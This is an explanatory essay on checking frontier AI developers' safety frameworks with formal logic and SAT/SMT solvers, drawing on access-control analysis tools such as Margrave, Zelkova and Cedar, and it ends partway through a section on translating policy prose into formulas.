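# Checking frontier AI safety commitments with formal logic

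## What frontier safety commitments say and what a computer could check

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments: if a model meets a stated condition, called the trigger, the developer will take a stated action, such as tightening security, withholding the model or stopping its training.

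Promises of this form suit formal logic. Programs already check similar rules in other fields, such as the access-control rules that determine who may open which files on a computer system. These programs find cases that no rule covers, rules that can never apply, and pairs of rules that nobody could obey at once. Whether they could do the same for AI companies' safety promises depends on how the promises are worded and how much of their content can be translated into symbols.

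### From a 2023 idea to twelve published policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. The first RSP centred on a conditional commitment. Anthropic defined levels of capability, matched each with required protections, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the governance research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework.

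Sixteen companies then promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a protocol of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements.

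| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

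(A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Whoever steals them has the model.)

The elements fit together as a conditional. The capability threshold is the "if", and developers use evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed it. Safeguards, security and halts are the "then", and the accountability provisions set out who decides and who checks. All twelve policies contain deployment safeguards, but only nine contain capability thresholds. In the other three, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, the safeguards do not depend on a capability threshold in the usual way, so a logical checker would have less to check.

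OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the plainest if-then structure. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI must then apply security controls of a matching standard, add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company, and add safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it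 has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. The policy still contains capability thresholds, for instance for AI systems that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, but it pairs each threshold with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. Promises to delay development appear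 in an appendix and depend on the competition. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own.

The document's firmest duties concern reporting and governance. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report.

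Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It groups these levels under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

### The versions in force

Anyone who encodes one of these policies has to choose a version first. The RSP in force in December 2026 is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and is the fifth version since February. Anthropic's (2026) page of current and past versions, last updated on 2 December, lists nothing later.

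OpenAI's latest published text is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, but on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds that OpenAI had mostly drafted in 2023. By then the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It appears not to have published the new framework by early December.

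For Google DeepMind, METR's list of December 2025 gives version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. A later edition may since have replaced it.

### Why the wording now has legal weight

For two years these documents were promises, and a company that broke them risked only its reputation. California changed that with Senate Bill 53. METR reproduces its central clause, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer largely chooses the content but then has a legal duty to follow it, so if a trigger can be read in two ways, it is unclear which reading the law requires the developer to follow.

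Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to adopting a safety framework and carrying it out. Signing is voluntary and serves as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and they may add other metrics. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, so the framework always contains a trigger condition that has not yet been met.

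It is less clear which document the legal duty covers. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning, and addresses statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has made a similar split. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, written for SB 53 and the EU Code, and stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator would probably start with the compliance document and consult the older policy only where the two share terms. A fault in the older policy can still affect the compliance document, since OpenAI's new framework applies parts of the Preparedness Framework.

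The best record of faulty wording comes from a company's review of its own conduct. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. It had also replaced some placeholder test tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, which seems fair. But nobody outside the company could have determined from the text alone whether replacing the tasks was a breach, and someone might have to decide such a question under a statute that uses the words "comply with".

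### A policy small enough to check by hand

An invented example is enough to explain what a computer would do with such a text. Suppose a company publishes a policy of two rules:

1. If a model meets the danger threshold or an outside reviewer objects, the company will withhold the model.
2. If a model does not meet the danger threshold and its safeguards pass their test, the company will release the model.

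Both rules look sensible. Three statements determine which of them applies:

- D: the model meets the danger threshold.
- O: an outside reviewer objects.
- S: the safeguards pass their test.

A predicate is a named statement that is true or false in a given situation. A scenario assigns true or false to every predicate and so describes one possible situation. Three predicates give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios.

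| Scenario | D | O | S | Rules that apply | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 1 | withhold |
| 2 | true | true | false | 1 | withhold |
| 3 | true | false | true | 1 | withhold |
| 4 | true | false | false | 1 | withhold |
| 5 | false | true | true | 1 and 2 | withhold and release |
| 6 | false | true | false | 1 | withhold |
| 7 | false | false | true | 2 | release |
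| 8 | false | false | false | none | nothing stated |

Scenario 5 is a conflict because the company cannot meet both of its obligations. It must release the model because the model is below the threshold and its safeguards work, but it must also withhold the model because a reviewer has objected. Scenario 8 is a gap because neither rule requires the company to release or withhold the model. The model is below the threshold and nobody has objected, but the safeguards have failed their test.

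To hand the search to a machine, someone first writes an encoding, a version of the policy in a formal language with a fixed meaning. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the two rules become:

(D ∨ O) → withhold

(¬D ∧ S) → release

A solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and either finds a scenario that makes them all true or shows that none exists. Formulas for which such a scenario exists are satisfiable. To look for a conflict, one asks the solver for a scenario in which both triggers hold:

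(D ∨ O) ∧ (¬D ∧ S)

The second bracket makes D false and S true. With D false, the first bracket can be true only if O is true. That leaves scenario 5 and no other. To look for a gap, one asks for a scenario in which neither trigger holds:

¬(D ∨ O) ∧ ¬(¬D ∧ S)

The first half makes D and O false. With D false, the second half holds only if S is false too, so the answer is scenario 8.

An unsatisfiable result on the second query would have been as useful as a satisfiable one, because it would have proved that the company's rules cover every scenario the three predicates can describe. Careful reading can't prove this, since a reader who finds no gap may have missed one.

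A drafter who checks only whether the two rules can ever both hold will miss that the company cannot follow both in scenario 5. The policy passes this check because scenario 1 satisfies both rules, even given that nobody can withhold and release the same model.

The answers also depend on facts about the world that the policy's author may not have written down. Suppose outside reviewers only see models that meet the danger threshold. Then an objection implies D (O → D), and scenarios 5 and 6 cannot occur. This removes the conflict but not the gap. If the company added a third rule for models that fall below the threshold and draw a reviewer's objection, that rule would have an unreachable condition, meaning a trigger that no possible scenario satisfies. A person has to supply O → D because the solver has no information about how reviewers work. If that assumption is wrong, it will hide a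 real conflict.

In Scenario 3, the model is dangerous, its safeguards pass their test, and no one objects, but the company must still withhold the model. The commitments contain neither a gap nor a conflict here. The company may have intended this result, or it may have forgotten to let adequate safeguards permit a release. A solver can flag the result only if someone adds the expectation as another formula, for example that the company may release any model that has adequate safeguards and no objections.

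A person can check eight rows by hand, but each new predicate doubles the table, and thirty predicates give more than a billion scenarios. OpenAI's three categories with two thresholds each make six predicates and 64 combinations, not counting safeguards. If every model at Critical also counts as High, 27 combinations remain, but the person encoding the policy would have to supply that fact too. Solvers handle large tables by ruling out groups of scenarios at once. In the toy policy, setting D to true settles the first four rows in one step, because Rule 1 then applies and Rule 2 cannot.

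### From the toy to the real texts

Some provisions in the company policies translate almost as easily. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted. If H and R stand for these two conditions and E for the review, the rule is (H ∧ R) → E. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that the redactions keep an outside reader from assessing the conclusions. R is therefore four smaller predicates joined by "or", since on the natural reading a judgment by any one of the four is enough. The Trust can also request a review on its own initiative. A solver asked for a scenario in which a report on a highly capable model goes without a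 mandatory review would return the one in which none of the four finds the redactions significant and the Trust makes no request. Anthropic presumably intends this exception, since outsiders could then assess the public version.

H and R are both judgment predicates, meaning that their truth depends on someone's assessment. The solver takes that assessment as given and works out what follows from it. It cannot determine whether a report is too heavily redacted or whether Astra can break into well-defended systems. Policies differ in how much they leave to such predicates, and Anthropic has moved towards leaving more. It used to attach lists of required controls to future levels of capability. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" and asks for arguments instead, while conceding that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A single predicate such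 as "the argument is strong" is easy to encode, but someone must still assess the argument, which is the hard part.

For some weeks during the Astra episode, OpenAI's position was that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had found neither that the model met the threshold nor that it did not. An encoder cannot represent this position with a single true-or-false predicate for the threshold, but could use two predicates, one for "OpenAI has determined that the model meets the threshold" and one for "OpenAI has ruled it out". Both would be false in August 2026. Choosing between the two encodings is useful because it forces someone to ask which of those states the halt depends on.

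No one appears to have published an encoding of a whole frontier safety framework. METR's comparison is structured, but METR sorted the excerpts by reading them, and counting the policies that contain halting conditions doesn't show whether those conditions ever apply. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that this should ideally amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case helps establish whether a judgment predicate is true, but not whether the rules around that predicate fit together. The evidence on how well machines can check whether rules fit together comes from fields with longer experience of doing so, first access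 control, then software requirements and law.

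## How solvers find faults in access-control policies

An access-control policy determines which requests from users and programs a computer system allows or refuses. Researchers have checked such policies automatically for more than two decades, and Amazon does so every day for its cloud customers. Their results show what searching for gaps and conflicts achieves on rules that people rely on, and what form the rules must take for the search to work.

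### Requests, decisions and precedence

A request names a subject, an action and a resource, as when a student asks to view an exam paper. The policy works as a function that takes a request and returns a decision. In XACML, a standard language for writing these policies, the decision can be permit, deny or, if no rule covers the request, not-applicable. The gap in the toy policy would therefore be an ordinary result in XACML.

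Two rules can also match the same request and disagree. Suppose one hospital rule lets doctors read patient records, another bars staff on leave from reading them, and a doctor on leave asks to read a record. In XACML, the policy writer must choose a combining algorithm, which determines which rule prevails. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes three from the standard. Under permit-overrides, any permit wins, so the doctor can read the record. Under deny-overrides, any deny wins, so the request is refused. Under first-applicable, the first rule that gives a decision wins, so the result depends on the order of the rules.

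| Combining algorithm | Decision |
|---|---|
| Permit-overrides | permit |
| Deny-overrides | deny |
| First-applicable, doctors' rule first | permit |
| First-applicable, leave rule first | deny |

Deny-overrides would also have settled the conflict in the toy policy, in favour of withholding the model. But it hides the conflict, so a policy writer who never thought about doctors on leave gets a decision without a warning. *Access-Control Policies via Belnap Logic* (2008) describes a language that keeps conflicts visible by letting a policy return any of four values: grant, deny, conflict or undefined.

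### How Margrave represents a policy

Fisler and her colleagues built Margrave, a program that answers questions about XACML policies. Margrave creates a true-or-false variable for each attribute-value pair in the policy, such as "role = faculty" or "action = assign". These variables serve the same purpose as the predicates in the toy policy.

Margrave then turns the policy into a decision diagram, a branching chart read from the top. Each node tests one variable and has one branch for true and one for false. Each path ends in permit, deny or not-applicable. For example, a policy under which faculty can assign grades and students can receive them has five variables (faculty, student, assign, receive, grades) and so 32 combinations of true and false. If "faculty" and "student" are both false, the diagram leads straight to not-applicable, because the other three variables don't matter.

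The diagram stays small because Margrave stores identical parts only once and drops any variable that makes no difference. It also tests the variables in the same order on every path, so two policies that decide every request alike have the same diagram. In the worst case the diagram still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but Fisler and colleagues report that it often grows far more slowly in practice. They first tried writing policies as long lists of alternatives, but the formulas grew too large to be useful.

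Margrave builds a diagram for each rule and merges them into one for the whole policy. It moves down two diagrams at once and applies the combining algorithm when it reaches their endpoints. It adds assumptions about the world in a similar way. If nobody can be both faculty and student, Margrave ends every path on which someone is both at a fourth endpoint, "excluded by constraint", and ignores those paths in later queries.

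To check that students cannot assign final grades, Margrave queries the diagram for permitted requests in which a student assigns a final grade. If there are none, the property holds. Any request it finds breaks the property and is therefore a counterexample.

### A role overlap, worked through

The main example in the Margrave paper is loosely based on the grading rules at Brown University. There are internal grades and external grades, and faculty must take final responsibility for the external ones. The policy begins with two rules:

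1. A student may receive external grades.
2. A faculty member may assign and view both internal and external grades.

The university wants no student to be able to assign external grades. The rules seem to ensure this, since the only thing they let students do is receive grades. Write F for faculty, S for student, A for assign, V for view, R for receive, I for internal grades and E for external grades. The policy permits a request when this formula is true:

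(S ∧ R ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ (A ∨ V) ∧ (I ∨ E))

To test the property, one adds the forbidden case (S ∧ A ∧ E) and looks for a scenario that satisfies both.

One such scenario has S, R, A and E true and F false. A student asks to receive a grade and to assign one in the same request, and Rule 1 permits the request because it includes receiving. XACML allows this because an action can be a set of values. Fisler and colleagues excluded it by assuming that each request contains exactly one action and one resource. R must then be false whenever A is true, so Rule 1 can no longer apply, and what is left of the query is:

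F ∧ S ∧ A ∧ E

This still has a solution, a person who is both faculty and student. Rule 2 lets that person assign external grades, perhaps including their own. Each rule is sensible alone, and neither refers to someone with both roles. The unintended permission arises because the two roles can overlap.

Adding the assumption ¬(F ∧ S), that nobody holds both roles, makes the query unsatisfiable and so proves the property. But the university then has to make sure the assumption holds. The proof no longer applies to a professor who enrols in an evening class, for example. Fisler and colleagues leave it to the organisation's managers to decide which roles may overlap, and they want the surrounding software checked against the same assumptions.

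The problem returns when the university lets relatives of faculty enrol in courses. Margrave finds that a professor whose spouse is also a professor can both assign and receive external grades. Adding a constraint that nobody is both faculty and faculty family removes this counterexample. But universities employ married couples, so the constraint is really a new rule about who may enrol, and someone has to enforce it.

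### Comparing two versions of a policy

Property checks work only for properties that someone has thought of, but Margrave's change-impact analysis doesn't need any properties. It takes two versions of a policy, moves down their diagrams together and labels each endpoint with the pair of results, such as "not-applicable before, permit now". Each diagram has four possible endpoints, which gives sixteen possible pairs. The output lists every kind of request for which the two results differ.

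In the grading example, a careless author adds teaching assistants and gives them the same rights as faculty. The comparison lists eight changes because each of the four below appears twice, once for assistants who are students and once for assistants who are not.

| Grades | Action by a teaching assistant | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | view | not-applicable | permit |
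| Internal | assign | not-applicable | permit |
| External | view | not-applicable | permit |
| External | assign | not-applicable | permit |

Adding assistants should not have affected access to external grades, so the last two rows show a mistake. Fisler and colleagues found most of the errors in their example by inspecting changes like these, without stating any properties. Margrave does not rank the changes by danger. A switch from deny to permit may leak information, while the reverse may lock out people who need access, and only a person who knows the purpose of the edit can tell which is a fault.

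Users can also query the list of differences, for example to confirm that an edit did not affect access to external grades. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides on a later version of the tool, lists "prefer examples to proofs" as a principle. This suits policy authors, most of whom can judge a concrete case more easily than a formula.

### Speed and faults on a real system

Fisler and colleagues also ran Margrave on the policy of Continue, a web application that academic conferences had used to handle submissions and reviews. The policy has 50 variables, which allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Margrave took about two seconds to build the policy's diagram, which had 1,268 nodes, or 817 once they added constraints. Each of twelve property checks finished faster than the millisecond clock could measure, and a comparison of two versions took two milliseconds.

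The Continue example is good evidence that the method is fast, but weaker evidence that it catches faults people miss. Some of the errors Margrave reported came from the way the researchers had modelled the policy. Others looked like software bugs, which the researchers were still investigating, and the paper gives no count of either kind. Continue's developers had also already found role conflicts through ordinary testing, which is why the application had a role-based policy.

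A security specialist at a large American financial institution told researchers that its policies typically had 5 to 20 attribute-value pairs, with about 100 as a clear upper bound. A published case from a European bank appeared to need at least 432. A safety framework would probably need no more predicates than these policies, so its size alone is unlikely to prevent anyone from checking it.

### Firewall rules that never apply

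Better evidence of human error comes from firewalls, which decide which traffic may enter or leave a network. A firewall holds an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. Because order matters, a rule can look correct and have no effect. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) assumes that a firewall blocks any traffic that no rule matches. The paper defines five anomalies, shown here with invented examples.

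| Anomaly | What it means | Example (rules in order) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything the later rule matches | Block all traffic from office A. Accept web traffic from office A. |
| Correlation | Two rules with opposite actions each match part of the other's traffic | Block all traffic from office A. Accept all traffic to the mail server. |
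| Generalization | A later rule with the opposite action matches everything the earlier rule matches, and more | Accept web traffic from office A. Block all traffic from office A. |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would change nothing | Accept all traffic from office A. Accept web traffic from office A. |
| Irrelevance | The traffic that the rule describes never passes through this firewall | Block traffic between two offices on the same side of the firewall. |

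Shadowed and irrelevant rules have unreachable conditions. A program can find shadowing from the rules alone, but it needs a map of the network to find irrelevance. Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing and redundancy as errors, and correlation and generalization only as warnings. Administrators often deliberately write a narrow exception followed by a broad rule. A program cannot distinguish these exceptions from mistakes, so they made their tool report anomalies without correcting them.

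They also asked twelve network administrators to write rules from a set of security requirements, once for a single firewall (about 40 rules) and once for a network with three firewalls (about 90 rules). The tool calculated anomalies as a share of all rules.

| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

Twelve people is a small sample, and the counts include redundant rules, which waste time but don't let the wrong traffic through. The increase from one firewall to three is still striking. With several firewalls, one may block traffic that another further along is set to accept, even if each list of rules has no faults on its own. Companies that spread their safety duties over several documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, run a similar risk.

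### Zelkova and the policies of Amazon's customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power, and its customers write policies that control access to their own data. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Amazon's checking tool, Zelkova, in 2018. AWS has built precedence into its policy language. It refuses every request by default, an allow statement overrides the default, and a deny statement overrides any allow. A whole policy therefore becomes a single formula, true for exactly the requests that it grants:

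(allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

The statements contain ranges of network addresses and text patterns such as "any file whose name begins with cs240/". True-or-false variables cannot easily express these, so Zelkova uses solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which can also reason about text, numbers and other kinds of data.

Zelkova's basic operation checks whether policy X is at most as permissive as policy Y. The solver looks for a request that X allows and Y does not (X ∧ ¬Y). If there is none, Y is an upper bound on X. A security team can therefore write its requirement as a policy, in a language it already knows, and check other policies against it.

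One policy in the paper lets everybody read everything in a course folder, except that students cannot read the exam answers. Its author was thinking about students and teaching assistants, but "everybody" includes the public, so a stranger could read the answers and any class roster in the folder.

In a second example, the owner of a message queue wants to accept messages only from one named source, and whether the policy enforces this depends on a single operator. With the ordinary operator, a message must name the right source. With a variant called ForAllValues, the source must be right only *if* the message names one. A message that names no source passes because the condition is vacuously true, meaning true only because the thing it describes does not exist. Anyone can then write to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks the ForAllValues policy as open to the world and the ordinary one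 as closed.

Text patterns with wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Still, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs three solvers at once and takes the first answer. Amazon built one of the three because the general-purpose solvers sometimes never finished on complicated patterns. If all three run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle, Zelkova returns "unknown".

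In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) puts the current figure at a billion. Many of these calls are automatic, since some services run a check whenever a customer changes a policy and others repeat their checks on a schedule. The totals show that the method is dependable and takes little enough computation to run constantly, but they don't measure how many faults it has found.

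### Cedar, a language designed for checking

Amazon had to fit Zelkova's analysis to a language that customers already used. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a new policy language designed together with its analysis. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. A forbid overrides any permit, and Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. Policy order doesn't matter, and the language has no general loops. Policy writers can also supply a schema, which lists every type of user, resource and action along with their attributes. A validator then rejects any policy that refers to something missing from the schema.

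These limits make three guarantees possible. The analysis is sound, so if it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every request. It is complete, so every violation it reports could happen. It is also decidable, meaning an algorithm exists that always reaches an answer. Torlak points out that Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete. On the example policies in the Cedar paper, answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

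Completeness depended on giving the solver facts that people take for granted. Cedar's groups can contain other groups, but never in a circle. Without that fact, a solver could raise a false alarm about two teams that each belong to the other. The designers had to add this as a constraint, just as someone had to specify how outside reviewers work in the toy policy.

Amazon released a set of analysis tools for Cedar in June 2025. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates them on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view photos they own, as well as any image file that is not private. A developer splits it into three shorter policies for readability:

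- Owners may view their own photos.
- Anyone may view image files.
- Nobody may view private files.

The tool reports that the new version is less permissive than the old one, though the two look equivalent. Because a forbid always overrides a permit, owners can no longer see their own private photos. Attaching the privacy condition to the second policy as an exception and dropping the third fixes this.

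Cedar has since moved beyond Amazon. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (January 2026) reported that it had joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's early-stage programme, and listed Cloudflare and MongoDB among its users. Torlak's paper adds machine-checked proofs that five analyses from an AWS service are correct. She also describes running a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. In each of three applications, the tool reported two possible mistakes, where one policy made another redundant or left it without effect. Each of the eight had at most fifteen policies, written by people who knew the language well.

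Some faults appeared before any solver ran. Cutler and colleagues found subtle bugs in Cedar's design by writing down exactly what each construct meant. Torlak reports that when developers later added dates and durations to the language, they had to resolve ambiguities in the written proposal before they could formalise it. That proposal was ordinary technical prose, so it resembles a company's safety framework more closely than any access rule does.

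### Why the languages have to be limited

A result in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) explains why these designers gave up so much expressive power. The paper models a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can change the table, for example when a file's owner gives someone else the right to read it or a program creates a new file. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a given user could ever acquire a given right through some sequence of commands.

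Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right will ever leak. Commands can keep adding rows and columns to the table of rights, so the table can serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer. Predicting a leak is then as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University course lecture, notes that the question remains undecidable even if the system never takes anything away. An algorithm exists for systems in which each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues called these "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected a proof about how hard this restricted case is.

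The result does not rule out checking a particular system or a well-chosen class of systems. It means that designers have to trade expressive power for a guaranteed answer. The tools described above all analyse a fixed policy and ask how it treats a request now, leaving out how people's rights might change later. They also restrict what a policy can contain:

- Margrave leaves out complex conditions and assumes that the policy names every value that can occur.
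- The firewall tool splits address and port ranges until no two partly overlap, so that it can classify any pair of rules.
- AWS's language has no loops or arithmetic.
- Cedar has no general loops, and its analysis works only on policies that fit a schema.

Safety commitments are harder to analyze as a fixed snapshot, since they include pauses, deadlines and procedures for amending the policy itself. But Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, identified several questions about policies in a changing environment that remain decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer them.

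### What carries over to safety commitments

Like an access-control policy, a safety framework can contain a condition that never applies, a person with two roles that should be separate, or an edit with unintended side effects. A solver would present each fault as a concrete case that an executive or a regulator could judge without knowing logic. Change-impact analysis looks especially useful because it doesn't require anyone to agree first on what the policy should achieve, and because companies revise these documents often.

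Access rules have a closed vocabulary. Cedar's validator rejects a term that the schema does not declare, whereas a company can write "a strong argument" or "imminently" in a safety commitment without defining either. Whoever translates the commitment into logic has to decide how many predicates such phrases stand for, and whether two similar phrases mean the same thing.

Access rules also depend on inputs that a computer can observe, such as a job title in a database or the network address of a request. Most triggers in safety frameworks instead depend on assessments that take weeks and may be inconclusive, as OpenAI's were for a time with Astra.

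The third difference is enforcement. A Cedar program reads the policy and refuses requests that the policy doesn't allow, so the text that the solver analyses is the text that takes effect. People carry out a safety framework, and they can miss a deadline, as Anthropic did. The encoding of a framework is also one reader's interpretation, so the company's policy may still have a gap even if a solver proves that the encoding has none.

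AWS denies any request that its policies don't cover, so a gap usually shows up when someone cannot open a file and complains. By contrast, a company that has made no commitment about a case is normally free to go ahead, and nobody is locked out. Gaps in safety frameworks are therefore more dangerous and easier to overlook. Conflicts may also be harder to resolve, because the nine common elements that METR counted do not include an order of precedence. If two commitments conflict, executives may have to choose between them while a model is waiting for release.

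Access-control tools also deal mainly with permissions, while much of a safety framework consists of duties to act. A decision to release or withhold a model fits the permit-or-deny pattern, but a duty to publish regular Risk Reports does not. Some access-control languages can attach obligations to a decision, but Margrave does not track those obligations.

Company policies most resemble access rules in their provisions on governance and reporting. These provisions concern recorded facts, such as whether the chief executive approved a report, whether enough employees received it and when the company published it. Someone encoding a policy could sensibly start with these clauses, because the solver's answers about them would depend least on judgment.

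## Turning a policy document into logic

Margrave, Zelkova and Cedar's analysis tools all start from rules already written in a formal language. A safety framework is written in ordinary prose, so a person has to translate it before a solver can analyze it. Any mistake in the translation carries over into the solver's answers.

### From sentence to formula

The translation is easiest to check when the encoder works in small steps. A sentence in the RSP about staff reports of noncompliance with the policy illustrates these steps. If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice".

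1. List the actors, models and events. The actors here are the employee who files the report, the people who investigate it, and the Board. The events are the report, the finding and the two kinds of notice. No model appears.
2. Choose the predicates. Let S mean "Anthropic has found the report substantiated", R "Anthropic has found that it involves a material safety risk", B "Anthropic promptly notifies the Board" and P "Anthropic gives public notice".
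3. Mark each statement as an obligation, a permission, a plan, a goal or an explanation. This sentence contains two kinds: telling the Board is an obligation, and telling the public is a permission.
4. Encode the conditions. Both parts depend on S ∧ R.
5. Add background facts. A report of non-compliance can be correct only if someone broke the policy. Anthropic had no reason to write this down, but a solver needs it.
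6. Record every interpretive choice beside the source text.

For this sentence, the record might look like this:

| Words in the policy | Choice made | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "promptly" | Part of predicate B, left to judgment | A fixed number of days |
| "we determine" | S and R become true when Anthropic reaches a finding | S and R are true whenever the facts are so |
| "may provide public notice" | A permission | A sign that Anthropic will usually do so |

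The second choice matters most. If S and R describe findings, the duty to notify the Board never arises when an investigation never ends, but if they describe facts, the duty can arise before anyone at the company knows about it. The wording favours findings, and Anthropic reduces the risk elsewhere by promising to investigate promptly and to update the Board every quarter on all such reports. Someone who sees only S ∧ R can't tell which reading the encoder chose. With the record of that choice, a critic can change one line and rerun the solver, which is useful because two careful people may well translate the same sentence differently.

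The third step also keeps some sentences out of the logic. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that Google's mitigations will reduce risk for society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This sentence only explains why Google wants the whole industry to act. If an encoder mistook it for a condition on Google's duties, those duties would lapse whenever a competitor did less.

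### Why "if A then B" is not enough

The obvious encoding of the Board clause, (S ∧ R) → B, rules out violations from the start. In ordinary logic, the formula means that Anthropic notifies the Board whenever both findings hold. A solver will therefore find no scenario in which S and R are true and B is false, but this result is not evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises.

The error then spreads to other clauses. If an encoder writes every commitment in the RSP as a fact of this kind, no scenario contains a breach, so by the background fact in step 5, no report of a breach can be correct. If the encoder also assumes that Anthropic's findings are accurate, S is false in every scenario, and the solver wrongly flags the Board clause as unreachable, even though that clause was written for cases in which something has gone wrong. Google's framework has a similar provision, under which Google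 reviews the framework at least once a year, and more often if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been materially undermined".

The toy policy avoided this problem because "withhold" stood for what the company must do, whether or not it did so. A more general repair gives each obligation a predicate for its breach. With ↔ for "exactly when", the Board clause becomes:

V ↔ (S ∧ R ∧ ¬B)

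V is true if Anthropic owed the Board a notice and didn't give one. The solver can check scenarios with and without a breach, and other rules can use V as a trigger. The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson proposed a similar reduction in the 1950s, defining an obligation as something that brings a sanction if neglected.

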